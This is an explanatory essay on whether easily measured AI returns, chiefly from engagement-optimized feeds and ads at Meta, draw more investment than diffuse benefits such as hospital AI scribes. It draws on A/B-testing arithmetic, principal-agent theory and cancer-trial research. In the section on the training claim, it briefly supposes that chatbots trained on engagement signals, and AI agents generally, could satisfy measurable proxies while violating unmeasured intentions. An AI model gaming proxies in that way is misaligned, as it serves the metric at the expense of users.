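# Why the easiest-to-measure AI returns come from engagement optimization, and what that selects for

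## What makes a return on AI easy or hard to measure

Engagement optimization means adjusting a product so that people use it more, as recorded in time spent, sessions, replies, reactions and return visits. Social media companies do this mostly through recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or ads each person sees. Chatbot makers can do it too, by training a model to give answers that bring people back. Companies also use AI for drug research, programming, customer support and paperwork, where the gains may be larger but harder to see in financial accounts. Does engagement optimization get more money and computing power than it should because companies can measure engagement so easily? If so, does that change what developers train advanced AI systems to do?

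The answers to both questions depend on the difference between a measurable return and a diffuse benefit. A measurable return is a gain that a company can quantify and attribute to one change soon after making it. A diffuse benefit is a real gain spread over so many people, tasks or years that no single account records it.

The effects of a change to a social feed can be easier to measure than those of a tool for hospital staff. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that one update to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. After a week, the owner of a feed can check whether people who got a new ranking opened the app more often than people who kept the old one. Hospitals have bought AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft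 the clinical note. After a week, a hospital administrator knows how many doctors have tried the scribe, and perhaps how long they spent on their notes, but not whether they will see more patients, make fewer mistakes or stay longer in the job.

Many hospitals bought scribes anyway. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, gathered a taskforce of health systems to discuss their experience. In PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), one participant explains that the doctors were happy, which was reason enough to expand, and adds: "We will figure out the ROI in time". (ROI is return on investment.)

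### Four properties

A return is easy to measure when a computer logs the outcome, the outcome comes soon, the company can randomize the change across many independent users, and whoever pays for the change also collects the gain. A feed meets all four conditions. An AI scribe partly meets some of them, which makes it a more useful comparison than a tool that meets none.

A feed's servers record every tap and every second of viewing as a by-product of running the app. Hospital software also records a good deal, including the minutes a clinician spends in each note, but it does not record exhaustion, so hospitals have to ask about that in surveys. PHTI found that each institution chose its own metrics, and that metrics with similar names often had different definitions and data sources, which makes it hard to compare success across hospitals.

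Returns are also harder to measure when they take longer to appear. A new ranking changes the number of sessions within days. A hospital that hopes AI will help it keep doctors longer must wait years to find out, and pay, staffing and the software will all change in the meantime. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, told the taskforce that reported burnout fell by 40% in relative terms in a six-week survey of 223 people. Its survey of whether clinicians intended to leave showed no significant change. Six weeks is too short to tell whether lower burnout will lead to fewer resignations.

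Randomization requires someone who can assign the change by chance. A platform can do this without asking anyone, and one user's feed has little effect on most other users. Doctors usually choose whether to adopt an AI scribe, and those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Doctors also share patients, schedules and support staff, so giving one a scribe can affect a colleague's work.

A return is also easier to measure when whoever pays for the AI receives the gain. Meta pays for the computing power behind its rankings and sells the advertising that appears beside the posts. Li named engagement, and success in making money from it, as the two main drivers of the company's revenue. Meta can earn this revenue even if the people scrolling the feed are no better off. A hospital pays for the scribe, but much of the gain goes to the doctor, who gets home earlier, and to the patient, who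 gets more of the doctor's attention. The hospital earns more only if the doctor sees more patients or bills more fully for each visit.

The largest study of scribes illustrates how much work it takes to measure a benefit of this kind. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) pooled records from 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. At four of the five, clinicians opted in. The study used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same months. Adopters spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a drop of 10%. They also delivered about half a visit more per week, a rise of 1.7%, worth an estimated $167 a month per clinician. Work outside scheduled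 hours did not change significantly.

An administrator looking only at the adopters would have missed the extra visits. Before adjustment, adopters' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8. Non-adopters' visits fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5, and the estimated gain comes from that comparison. Mass General Brigham, whose investigators helped lead the study, says it tracked use for more than two years. Because the clinicians mostly chose for themselves whether to adopt, the result is an association and could have other explanations.

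### A/B tests and the number of people they need

The standard way to measure a change to a digital product is an A/B test. The company picks a metric, such as sessions per week, randomly assigns users to the old or the changed version, and compares the two groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in everything except the change. The comparison is still noisy, since some people open an app forty times a week and others twice, and two random groups will almost never have exactly the same average.

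How many people it takes to see past the noise depends on how widely they vary and on how small an effect the company wants to detect. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that both academia and industry use widely:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

n is the number of people in each arm, σ is the standard deviation of the metric (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average), and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Experimenters accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change does nothing, which contributes 1.96, and they want an 80% chance of catching a real effect, which contributes 0.84. Squaring the sum of these numbers and doubling it gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

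The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Suppose users average ten sessions a week with a standard deviation of ten, so that the standard deviation equals the mean. To detect a change of 0.15%, a company needs 16 / 0.0015², or about 7.1 million users per arm. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so the two arms together would include about 0.7% of them.

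With the same spread, the rule also gives the smallest detectable change, which is 4 divided by the square root of n. A firm that can put 2,500 staff in each arm can detect changes of about 8%, but not much smaller ones.

| People in each arm | Smallest change the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 80 | 45% |
| 2,500 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |
| 7.1 million | 0.15% |

Engineers working on feeds can therefore test many tiny improvements one at a time and keep those that work. A hundred gains of 0.15% compound to about 16%. With office tools, even a large gain can be hard to detect. If a firm with 5,000 employees bought a tool that saved each of them 5% of their working time, it would gain the equivalent of 250 extra people, but a simple experiment on its entire staff would probably fail to show it.

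*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the share of users (1%, 10% or 50%) and the length of the test as choices for the experimenter. An employer can't easily add people to its test, because it is limited to its existing staff. It can run the test for longer, but one person's weeks tend to resemble each other, so extra weeks add less information than extra people would.

The rule exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes a simple comparison of two groups of independent people. Experimenters can remove much of the noise by comparing each person with their own past. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial, did this with 238 physicians in three groups, two of which received scribes from different makers. With about 80 people per group, the table above suggests a limit of 45%. The trial's actual margins of error imply a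 limit nearer 11%, which is much better but still coarse. One scribe cut the time doctors spent in notes by 9.5%, with a plausible range from 1.8% to 17.2%. The other cut it by 1.7%, with a plausible range from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase. A hospital that bought the second product could not tell from this trial whether it had cut doctors' note-writing time by nearly a tenth or increased it.

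Platforms can use the same correction, so the gap between them and employers remains. Detecting the extra half-visit a week that Rotenstein and colleagues found would take roughly 23,000 clinicians per arm in a simple comparison, given how much weekly visits vary in their data. They detected it with far fewer by following the same clinicians month after month and pooling data from five institutions, which few hospitals could do alone.

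### Proxies and training objectives

Even a perfectly precise test measures only what someone chose to count. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the thing one cares about, such as counting sessions to gauge whether people enjoy an app. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. People open an app more when they enjoy it, so sessions and enjoyment rise together across ordinary changes. But there are other ways to raise sessions, such as needless notifications or posts that provoke a quarrel. A company that searches hard for whatever raises sessions will find those too, and a test of sessions can't show which changes made the app more enjoyable.

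Hospitals face the same problem. The easiest way to earn revenue from an AI scribe is for doctors to see more patients. But participants in the PHTI taskforce warned that tracking how many patients each doctor sees could undo the relief from burnout that scribes provide and discourage clinicians from using them. Doctors would have little reason to use a scribe if they expected more appointments to fill the time it saved.

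A machine learning system can learn to produce the proxy itself. A recommender learns largely from logs of whether users watched, skipped, liked or shared each post it showed them. The model learns to predict those actions, engineers combine the predictions into a score, and the feed puts high-scoring posts at the top. A/B tests then help the company decide which version of the score to keep. Measurable quantities therefore serve as both the training labels and the grounds for launching the system.

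A chatbot's objective is less direct. A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of treating users. It learns that mostly in post-training, the later stage that shapes its behavior. In a common version, people rate or compare responses, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings and use its scores to guide the chatbot's training. The raters may be paid staff following written guidelines or users clicking a thumbs-up. Developers can also use signals based on whether people continue the conversation or return the next day. A company's commercial metrics could enter the model through the choice among these signals.

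### The capital claim and the training claim

The worry about engagement optimization contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

According to the capital claim, uses with measurable returns attract more money and computing power than their worth justifies. If companies invest in feeds because feeds earn more than anything else they could build, measurement has led them to the right investment. Supporting the claim requires cases where companies fund the more measurable of two uses even though the other is worth about as much or more.

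For *The GenAI Divide*, a widely quoted report, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 of AI spending among business functions. Sales and marketing received the largest share, partly, the researchers argue, because "outcomes can be measured easily", although back-office uses often gave better returns. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company told them that a tool might help scientists get their equipment faster, but that this was several steps removed from the company's profits. The evidence is limited, because the report gives the sales and marketing share as about 70% in one place and 50% in another, and the spending was hypothetical, though Fortune (2025) presented the finding as a fact about actual budgets. Poor measurement is also unlikely to be the only reason for any neglect of back-office uses, since the savings the report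 praises there include canceled outsourcing contracts and lower agency fees, which are easy to measure.

Heavy investment in uses with diffuse benefits, such as AI scribes, would count against the capital claim. PHTI reported that scribe companies received more than $600 million in investment over three years, and that some investors thought the field had too much capital. Hospitals bought scribes mainly to relieve burnout, without proof of a financial return. But PHTI also reported that without rigorous measurement, decision-makers would approve spending only up to a certain level. So weak measurement may limit how far a purchase grows without preventing it.

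There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any tilt toward the measurable will last. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that early commercial AI clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the output in seconds. But they expect AI to make measurable work cheap, which would shift profits to work that remains hard to measure, and they advise investors to put their money there. Their argument rests on a model rather than data. If investors follow the advice, any tilt of capital toward the measurable will be temporary.

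According to the training claim, developers' interest in measurable returns shapes what they train models to do, and so what the models become. Catalini and colleagues warn more generally that AI agents may satisfy measurable proxies while violating intentions that nobody measured. The claim would be more plausible if a commercial metric entered training and the model's behavior shifted toward it in ways that left users somewhat worse off. It would be less plausible if models trained with and without an engagement signal behaved much the same, or if developers earned their money from engagement but trained on something unrelated. It would also be less plausible if developers dropped a signal that raises use once they saw it making the model worse, or if the easily measured rewards mostly taught models to do what users wanted anyway.

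Both claims concern measurability, which is broader than engagement. When a coding model writes a program, a computer can check whether it passes its tests without measuring anyone's attention. A sale that follows an ad is also measurable. So evidence that money goes to what can be measured would not by itself show that it goes to engagement. Engagement is easy to count everywhere, but it is a measurable return only where more use brings in more money. On a free app with advertising, each extra session is another chance to show an ad. When a chatbot subscriber on a flat monthly fee talks for an extra hour, that hour uses computing power and brings in money only if it contributes to a renewal.

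## Why money follows what can be measured: a simple model and the case of cancer drugs

Economists studied a version of the capital claim, that measurable uses attract more money than they deserve, long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed an American dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills tested on standardized exams. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model to work out when a fixed salary is better.

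### Paying for one task out of two

In the model, an employer hires a worker whose effort it cannot observe directly. It sees only a signal, s = t + ε, where t is the effort the worker puts into a task and ε is random error. The worker's pay is a linear function of the signal:

w = αs + β

β is the fixed wage, and α is the commission rate, the extra pay for each extra unit of measured performance. Because of the error, a commission makes the worker's income depend partly on luck. A worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay for putting up with this, equal to ½rα²σ², where r is the strength of the dislike and σ² is the variance of the error. When there is only one task, or when several tasks don't compete for effort, the best commission is

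α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²)

B′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, and C″ is how fast the worker's cost of each extra bit of effort rises. With a perfect signal, the worker should get the full value of the extra effort. If B′ and rC″ both equal 1, a variance of 1 halves the commission and a variance of 4 cuts it to a fifth.

The answer changes when tasks compete for time. Suppose a teacher can spend time on basic skills, which exams measure, or on higher-order thinking, which they don't. The school can't pay directly for teaching thinking, and every increase in the bonus for test scores draws time away from it. The only way to encourage it through pay is to cut the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore subtract the value of the displaced, unmeasured teaching from B′ in their formula for the best bonus. The adjustment reverses if work on one task makes the other easier. If drilling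 grammar makes it easier to teach good writing, for example, the school should raise the bonus.

In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor likes working up to a point, so for a fixed fee he will do a fair amount of work and divide his time as the homeowner asks. Once the contract includes a bonus for punctuality, an hour of careful work takes as much effort as an hour of fast work but pays less, so he spends all his time on speed. A fixed fee is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

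Fast-food chains seemed to fit the theory. McDonald's, Burger King and similar firms owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that because a franchisee also owns the store's long-term value, they have a reason not to run it down to raise this month's sales. A salaried manager with a sales bonus would have no such reason.

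In the model, then, effort and money need not flow to whatever is measurable. An employer who understands the problem can weaken the incentives, or put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that firms' research departments may be an example of such a split, though they warn that firms can't always separate tasks such as producing a lot and producing it well. A technology company could likewise give its advertising team revenue targets and its research laboratory a fixed budget, but someone would still have to decide how large each group's budget should be.

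### Dividing a computing budget

An invented example shows how poor measurement could distort that decision. A firm has 100 units of computing power to divide between project A, whose value it measures fully, and project B, whose value it measures only in part. A project that receives x units produces 10√x in value, so returns diminish. The first 25 units produce 50, and the next 75 produce only another 50. The firm credits B with a share m of what it really produces. If A receives a units, the firm tries to maximize

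10√a + m × 10√(100 − a)

It earns the most credit, by its own count, when the last unit of computing adds the same credit in either project. That happens when a = 100 / (1 + m²).

| Share of B's value that the firm credits (m) | Units to A | Units to B | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 141.4 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 134.2 |
| 0.2 | about 96 | about 4 | 117.7 |

If the firm sees only half of B's value, it gives B 20% of the computing. The firm's accounts don't reveal the mistake, because they show the 80/20 split producing about 112 and an even split only 106. When all of B's value is counted, the loss is just 5%. It is small because the units moved from B still produce some value in A, and the units B keeps are its most productive. If the firm sees only a fifth of B's value, the loss rises to 17%. A very lopsided budget is therefore weak evidence of large waste.

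The loss depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns follow x raised to the power of 0.8 instead of the square root, a firm that credits half of B's value gives A 97 of the 100 units, and the loss roughly doubles, to 10%.

The firm may also overvalue A. Suppose a quarter of A's measured value is offset by harm to other people, such as time that users later regret spending. A is then worth 7.5√x, and the best split gives 36 units of computing to A and 64 to B, for a total of 125. The firm's 80/20 split produces 111.8, which is 11% less. If the firm had counted B's full value and ignored only the harm to others, it would have split the computing evenly and produced 123.7, within about 1% of the best result. With these numbers, ignoring the harm reduces the total only slightly by itself, but much more when the firm also undervalues B.

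### Cancer trials and the wait for results

Unfunded projects leave no record, so it is hard to tell whether real firms make this kind of mistake. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for missing projects in cancer research, where the type and stage of a cancer are a good guide to how long a drug trial would take. To get a cancer drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but not if most live for a decade.

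Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. One, paid for by a private company, Cougar Biotechnology, tested a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body (metastatic cancer). It took three years in all, with a median follow-up of 12.8 months, and found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. The other, paid for by the government's National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It took 18 years, with a median follow-up of 9.1 years.

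Budish and colleagues matched patients' survival records to a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 enrolled patients with localized cancer, whose five-year survival rate is about 70%. More than 17,000 trials were for cancers that had come back after treatment, and about 500 were for preventing cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients. The registry counts trials rather than dollars, so it shows only indirectly where the money went.

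Companies may have had good reasons for these choices. Early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients with late-stage disease might be willing to pay more. To test such explanations, Budish and colleagues used surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measurements that regulators accept as a proxy for survival. For leukemias and lymphomas, the FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and related bone marrow measures. Companies relied on surrogates for 92% of the approved blood cancer drugs in the sample, compared with 53% of drugs for other cancers.

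At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers. The number of trials fell as survival rose for other cancers, but not for blood cancers. Where patients die quickly, a surrogate saves little time, and blood cancers there had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have attracted extra trials there too. This is good evidence that the wait itself discourages research.

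A preference for short trials isn't necessarily a mistake, since patients benefit from getting a drug sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared companies with public funders, which also value speed but don't depend on profits from the drug. For every 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded ones by about 13%. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and named a sponsor, essentially all had public funding. The comparison is limited because about half of the trials name no sponsor. Public funders may also deliberately fill gaps that companies leave, which would make the difference larger than the actual distortion.

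The history of prevention drugs fits the same explanation. The FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and all six depended on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, showed that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, so they did not have to wait to see who developed cancer.

To estimate the harm from the delays, Budish and colleagues asked how patients would have fared if survival in other cancers had improved as it did in blood cancers between 1973 and 2003. Five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, the total is about 890,000 years. Valued at $100,000 a year, the loss is $89 billion, with a plausible range from $7 billion to $172 billion. Faster trials would help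 patients even if every company chose perfectly, so Budish and colleagues warn against reading this figure as the loss caused by companies' bad choices.

### Patents, impatience and regulators

Two things could make companies avoid long trials more than society would want. Companies may be too impatient for profits, or patents may run out too soon. An American patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin. A drug that takes three years to test has 17 years of protection left, while one that takes 18 years has only two. (A 1984 law restores up to five years for some drugs.)

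Budish and colleagues compare the years of monopoly profit that a company can expect with the years for which the drug will be useful, counting later years for less. If companies are no more impatient than society, the ratio is

1 − δ^(20 − d)

d is the number of years until the drug goes on sale, and δ is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. With δ at 0.9, the company's monopoly covers 83% of the drug's useful life after a three-year delay and 19% after an 18-year delay. If companies also discount each future year by an extra 5%, the figures fall to 55% and 7%. Patents and impatience therefore reinforce each other. The trial data do not reveal which matters more, as Budish and colleagues acknowledge.

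If patents are the main cause, the results have limited relevance for AI. A company that builds an office assistant doesn't lose years of patent protection while it waits to learn whether the assistant works. It can also start selling at once. Hospitals, for example, bought AI scribes without proof of a financial return. A drug company can't sell a cancer drug until the FDA approves it, so a slow trial delays its revenue as well as its evidence.

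Survival is also easy to measure, since death is about as clear an outcome as medicine has. The cancer evidence concerns results that come late, whereas a diffuse benefit may be hard to detect however long one waits. Even a benefit that researchers could demonstrate may attract no investment. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial testing whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No profit-seeking firm would pay for it, because anyone could use the result for free. In the computing example, m can be low because the firm can't measure B's value or can't collect that value as revenue, and better measurement helps only with the first problem.

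The findings on surrogates are more relevant to AI, because they suggest that an accepted early measure can draw investment toward work whose real benefits arrive late. But someone has to establish the measure. Most drugs for heart disease reached the market on evidence that they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol. Researchers first identified both as risk factors in the Framingham Heart Study, which ran for decades with federal funding. A company that paid for such a study would have given most of the benefit to its competitors. Hospitals that choose their own metrics for AI scribes have a similar problem. A common standard would help all of them, but no single hospital has much reason to develop it.

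A bad surrogate can also attract money to useless work. Levels of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein does not make the cancer progress. A drug could lower the level without helping anyone live longer, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

### Whether investors are short-sighted

Impatience, unlike patent law, could affect AI companies as much as drug companies, and economists disagree about how common it is. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones, assuming that closely held private firms face less pressure for short-term results. Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. An earlier working paper by the same economists, summarized by NYU Stern,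 put annual investment at nearly 10% of assets for private firms and 4% for listed ones.

Private and listed companies differ in many ways, so a gap in average investment could have several causes. The differences between industries are more persuasive evidence of short-term pressure. Asker and colleagues found the gap especially in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is where that pressure should be strongest.

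Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, looked instead for the damage that lasting short-termism should have caused. Critics have accused American companies of short-termism for at least 35 years, yet Kaplan found little sign of harm in corporate profits, venture capital, private equity or company valuations. An article from Chicago Booth, Kaplan's business school, summarizes the argument that companies could hardly have kept raising profits for 30 years while sacrificing their future.

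That reasonably answers the charge that companies are ruining themselves, but it does less to refute the capital claim, because a company can neglect benefits that mostly go to other people for decades and still report record profits. The evidence from Asker and colleagues is also limited, because it covers how much companies invest, not whether they favor projects with measurable returns.

Investors also pay a great deal for some very uncertain and distant payoffs. *short termism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of very highly valued startups with no revenue, and argues that many companies might even be too focused on the long run. These examples make it hard to believe that investors simply refuse to wait. But investors in such a startup expect a single company to collect the profits eventually. They can't buy shares in a benefit spread thinly across thousands of employers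 and patients.

### Misdirection without a measurement problem

Markets can also send research in the wrong direction even when everyone can measure the results. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) concentrates on two causes. First, companies overdevelop technologies that impose costs on outsiders, such as fossil fuels, when they don't have to pay those costs. Second, products with higher markups draw researchers toward them, even if the alternatives would do more good.

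In health care, Acemoglu compared technologies that prevent disease with those that treat it. Data on 71 technologies suggested that a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on treatment. Yet companies that specialize in treatment charged about 170% above cost, while those that specialize in prevention charged about 46% above cost. Acemoglu estimated from the markups alone that the best ratio of treatment technology to prevention technology would be a little under half the ratio the market produces. The resulting loss is equivalent to 5% or 6% of health care consumption.

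This could also explain the shortage of research on cancer prevention. A company could know exactly how many cancers a vaccine would prevent and still prefer to develop a late-stage treatment that it can sell at a higher markup. In that case, shorter trials would help less than Budish and colleagues' results suggest. But their comparison of blood cancers with other cancers is evidence that delay matters too, since markups don't obviously explain why an accepted blood test would lead to more trials.

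Acemoglu also thinks AI developers may be putting too much effort into automation, partly because researchers admire systems that match human performance. He has no estimate of that effect. His figures for automation, which come from patents filed between 1986 and 2015, imply that too much automation relative to tools that make workers more productive causes a modest loss of about 1% of consumption.

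He urges caution about all of these numbers because the estimates of markups and costs to outsiders are rough. He also accepts that governments might direct research worse than markets do, so he leaves aside researchers' enthusiasms and concentrates on those two factors, which economists can at least try to quantify without guessing which technology will succeed. His estimates therefore omit any distortion that is hard to measure.

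## Meta's feeds and advertising: what extra computing power buys

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and gets almost all its revenue from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) equaled more than half of its revenue. If the capital claim is true, evidence for it is likely to be found at Meta. But Meta also pays for AI projects that have earned little so far, which is evidence against the claim.

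### From chips to revenue

Meta's ad revenue is the number of ads it shows (impressions) multiplied by their average price. Extra computing power can raise both by improving Meta's predictions. When the feed better predicts what people want to watch, they stay longer and Meta can show them more ads. When the ad system better predicts who will buy something, advertisers will pay more for each ad.

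In the feed, extra computing power lets Meta use larger models that take in more of each user's history. The Reels update that raised Instagram sessions by 0.15% combined a new model of this kind with faster computation. Li, the chief financial officer, said that further changes in the third quarter raised time spent on Reels by more than 4% (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*). One change was to rank several videos as a sequence instead of judging each separately. Meta also runs every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels through a large language model, which labels features such as topic and tone for the ranking system to use. On the July 2026 call, Li said that total time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits over the year, largely because of better recommendations, and that time spent watching video on Facebook had grown by 9%.

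Better predictions can make ads more expensive and still leave advertisers better off. In an invented example, a shoe company will pay up to $20 for each sale. If one in every 1,000 people who see its ad buys a pair, showing the ad once is worth 2 cents to the company. Meta then predicts more accurately who will buy and finds an audience in which 1.2 people per 1,000 do, so each showing is worth 2.4 cents. Competing bids from other advertisers raise the price of a showing from 2 cents to 2.2 cents. Meta earns 10% more each time it shows the ad, and the shoe company's cost per sale falls from $20 to about $18.33.

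In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's ad impressions rose 14% from a year earlier and its average price per ad rose 12%. Together, these increases imply ad revenue growth of about 28%, close to the 27% Meta reported. The third-quarter figures in the table come from Meta (2026), EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) and Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure.

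| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad impressions, change over a year | +14% | +10% |
| Average price per ad, change over a year | +12% | +14% |
| Ad revenue | $59.4 billion | $63.1 billion |
| Total revenue | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating income | $18.8 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

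The fall in operating income comes mostly from a $9.89 billion charge for settling claims that Meta's products harmed teenagers, rather than from AI spending. Without the charge, costs would have risen by 36% over the year instead of 68%, which is still faster than revenue grew.

Engagement explains only part of the growth in ad revenue. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, reports that Meta had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter, about 3% more than the 3.54 billion reported in Finviz's *Meta's Q3 Earnings Call* for the same quarter of 2025. Impressions per user therefore rose by about 7%, partly because Meta showed ads in new places, such as the conversation app Threads. The 14% rise in ad prices contributed more to revenue growth. Li attributed the second quarter's price rise partly to better ad performance, but also to a stronger economy and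 exchange rates. The effects of extra attention and better ad matching are hard to separate completely, because people who spend longer in the apps leave more data for training the ad models.

### How Meta's models choose an ad

Meta has too many ads to examine each one closely whenever someone opens an app, so it selects them in stages. A system called Andromeda first narrows the ads to plausible candidates, and slower, more accurate models then rank them. The ranking models estimate how likely the person is to click on each ad and how likely they are to convert, which means taking an action the advertiser wants, such as buying something or installing an app.

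The largest of these models is GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model. In an engineering post about training GEM, Meta says the model learns from the content of ads and from users' behavior. Its inputs include the sequence of each person's past activity, their location, and what the ad looks like. GEM has trillions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) in lookup tables, which hold a list of numbers for each item the model may encounter. Each prediction uses only a few rows of these tables, while billions of other parameters are used every time.

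Processing long histories takes a lot of computation. GEM relates past actions to each other with attention, the method that language models use to relate words. Standard attention compares every entry in a history with every other, so a history with 10,000 entries would require 100 million comparisons. Meta's engineers found that they could divide the history into blocks of 64 entries and make comparisons only within each block, which reduces the number to 640,000. With this and many other efficiency improvements, they doubled the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that training uses, to between 20% and 25%. Over the same 12 months, the total computation for training GEM quadrupled, but Meta needed only about twice as much chip capacity.

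Meta uses GEM's output to train hundreds of smaller models, which are fast enough to choose the ads people see, rather than having GEM itself choose them (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*). The 2026 version of GEM replaced separate prediction systems for Facebook, Instagram and Reels. Spending on one large model can therefore improve ads in every app, including on surfaces too small to justify their own large model. When Meta (2025) introduced GEM, it said it expected to keep adding training capacity "at an attractive ROI".

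Meta's older method of finding suitable ads gives each candidate a separate score and keeps the highest. The Generative Recommender, introduced in the second quarter of 2026, instead uses a language model to process the ads and the person's preferences together and predict the best ad directly. This should help most with new ads, which have little click history to learn from. In early pilots, using language models to infer users' preferences raised conversions within apps advertised on Instagram by 1%.

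Meta wants to rebuild its feeds in a similar way. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li explained that the current ranking models identify a post by an ID that contains little information about it. Meta is developing "semantic IDs", codes that describe what a post contains. A future recommender could predict the code of the next item a person should see, much as a language model predicts the next token of text, and Meta would then look for a post or an ad that matches it. Feeds and ads would share one model, which would make it harder to tell how much of Meta's computing power serves each.

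### Scaling laws for recommenders

Before paying for a larger model, a company would like to know how much better it will be. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into training a model and the model's error. A common form is

E = E₀ + k / Cᵇ

E is the error, C is the amount of computation, and E₀ is the error that no amount of computation can remove, because people's choices are partly unpredictable. Engineers estimate k and b by training a series of smaller models. If the results fall on a smooth curve, engineers can extend it to forecast a larger model's performance.

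Engineers can measure the error of a click-prediction model with normalized entropy, one of the measures Meta uses for GEM. It compares the model's predictions with those of a baseline that gives everyone the average probability of clicking. A score of 1 means the model is no better than the baseline, and lower scores are better.

The returns can be predictable and still diminish quickly. If b is 0.1 (an illustrative value, not one from Meta), doubling the computation removes about 7% of the error above E₀. Halving that error takes about 1,000 times as much computation. A better design can get more improvement from the same added computation. In October 2025, PPC Land reported that Meta had doubled the performance benefit GEM gets from a given addition of data and computing power.

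In July 2026, Li said that Meta had trained a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws". She gave no exponent or curve, so outsiders can't calculate what the next billion dollars of chips would buy. A scaling law for error also wouldn't predict revenue directly, because some improvements in prediction may only change the order of two ads that would have earned the same amount. Still, unlike most buyers of AI, Meta can forecast the gain in accuracy before it trains the model, then run an A/B test on the finished model to measure what the gain is worth.

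### What the gains are worth

Meta credits improvements in its ads system, including GEM and models that learn from users' activity, with raising ad clicks by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeats the company's later claim, made in October, that GEM had raised conversions by 18.9% and the click-through rate, the share of ads that people click on, by 12%.

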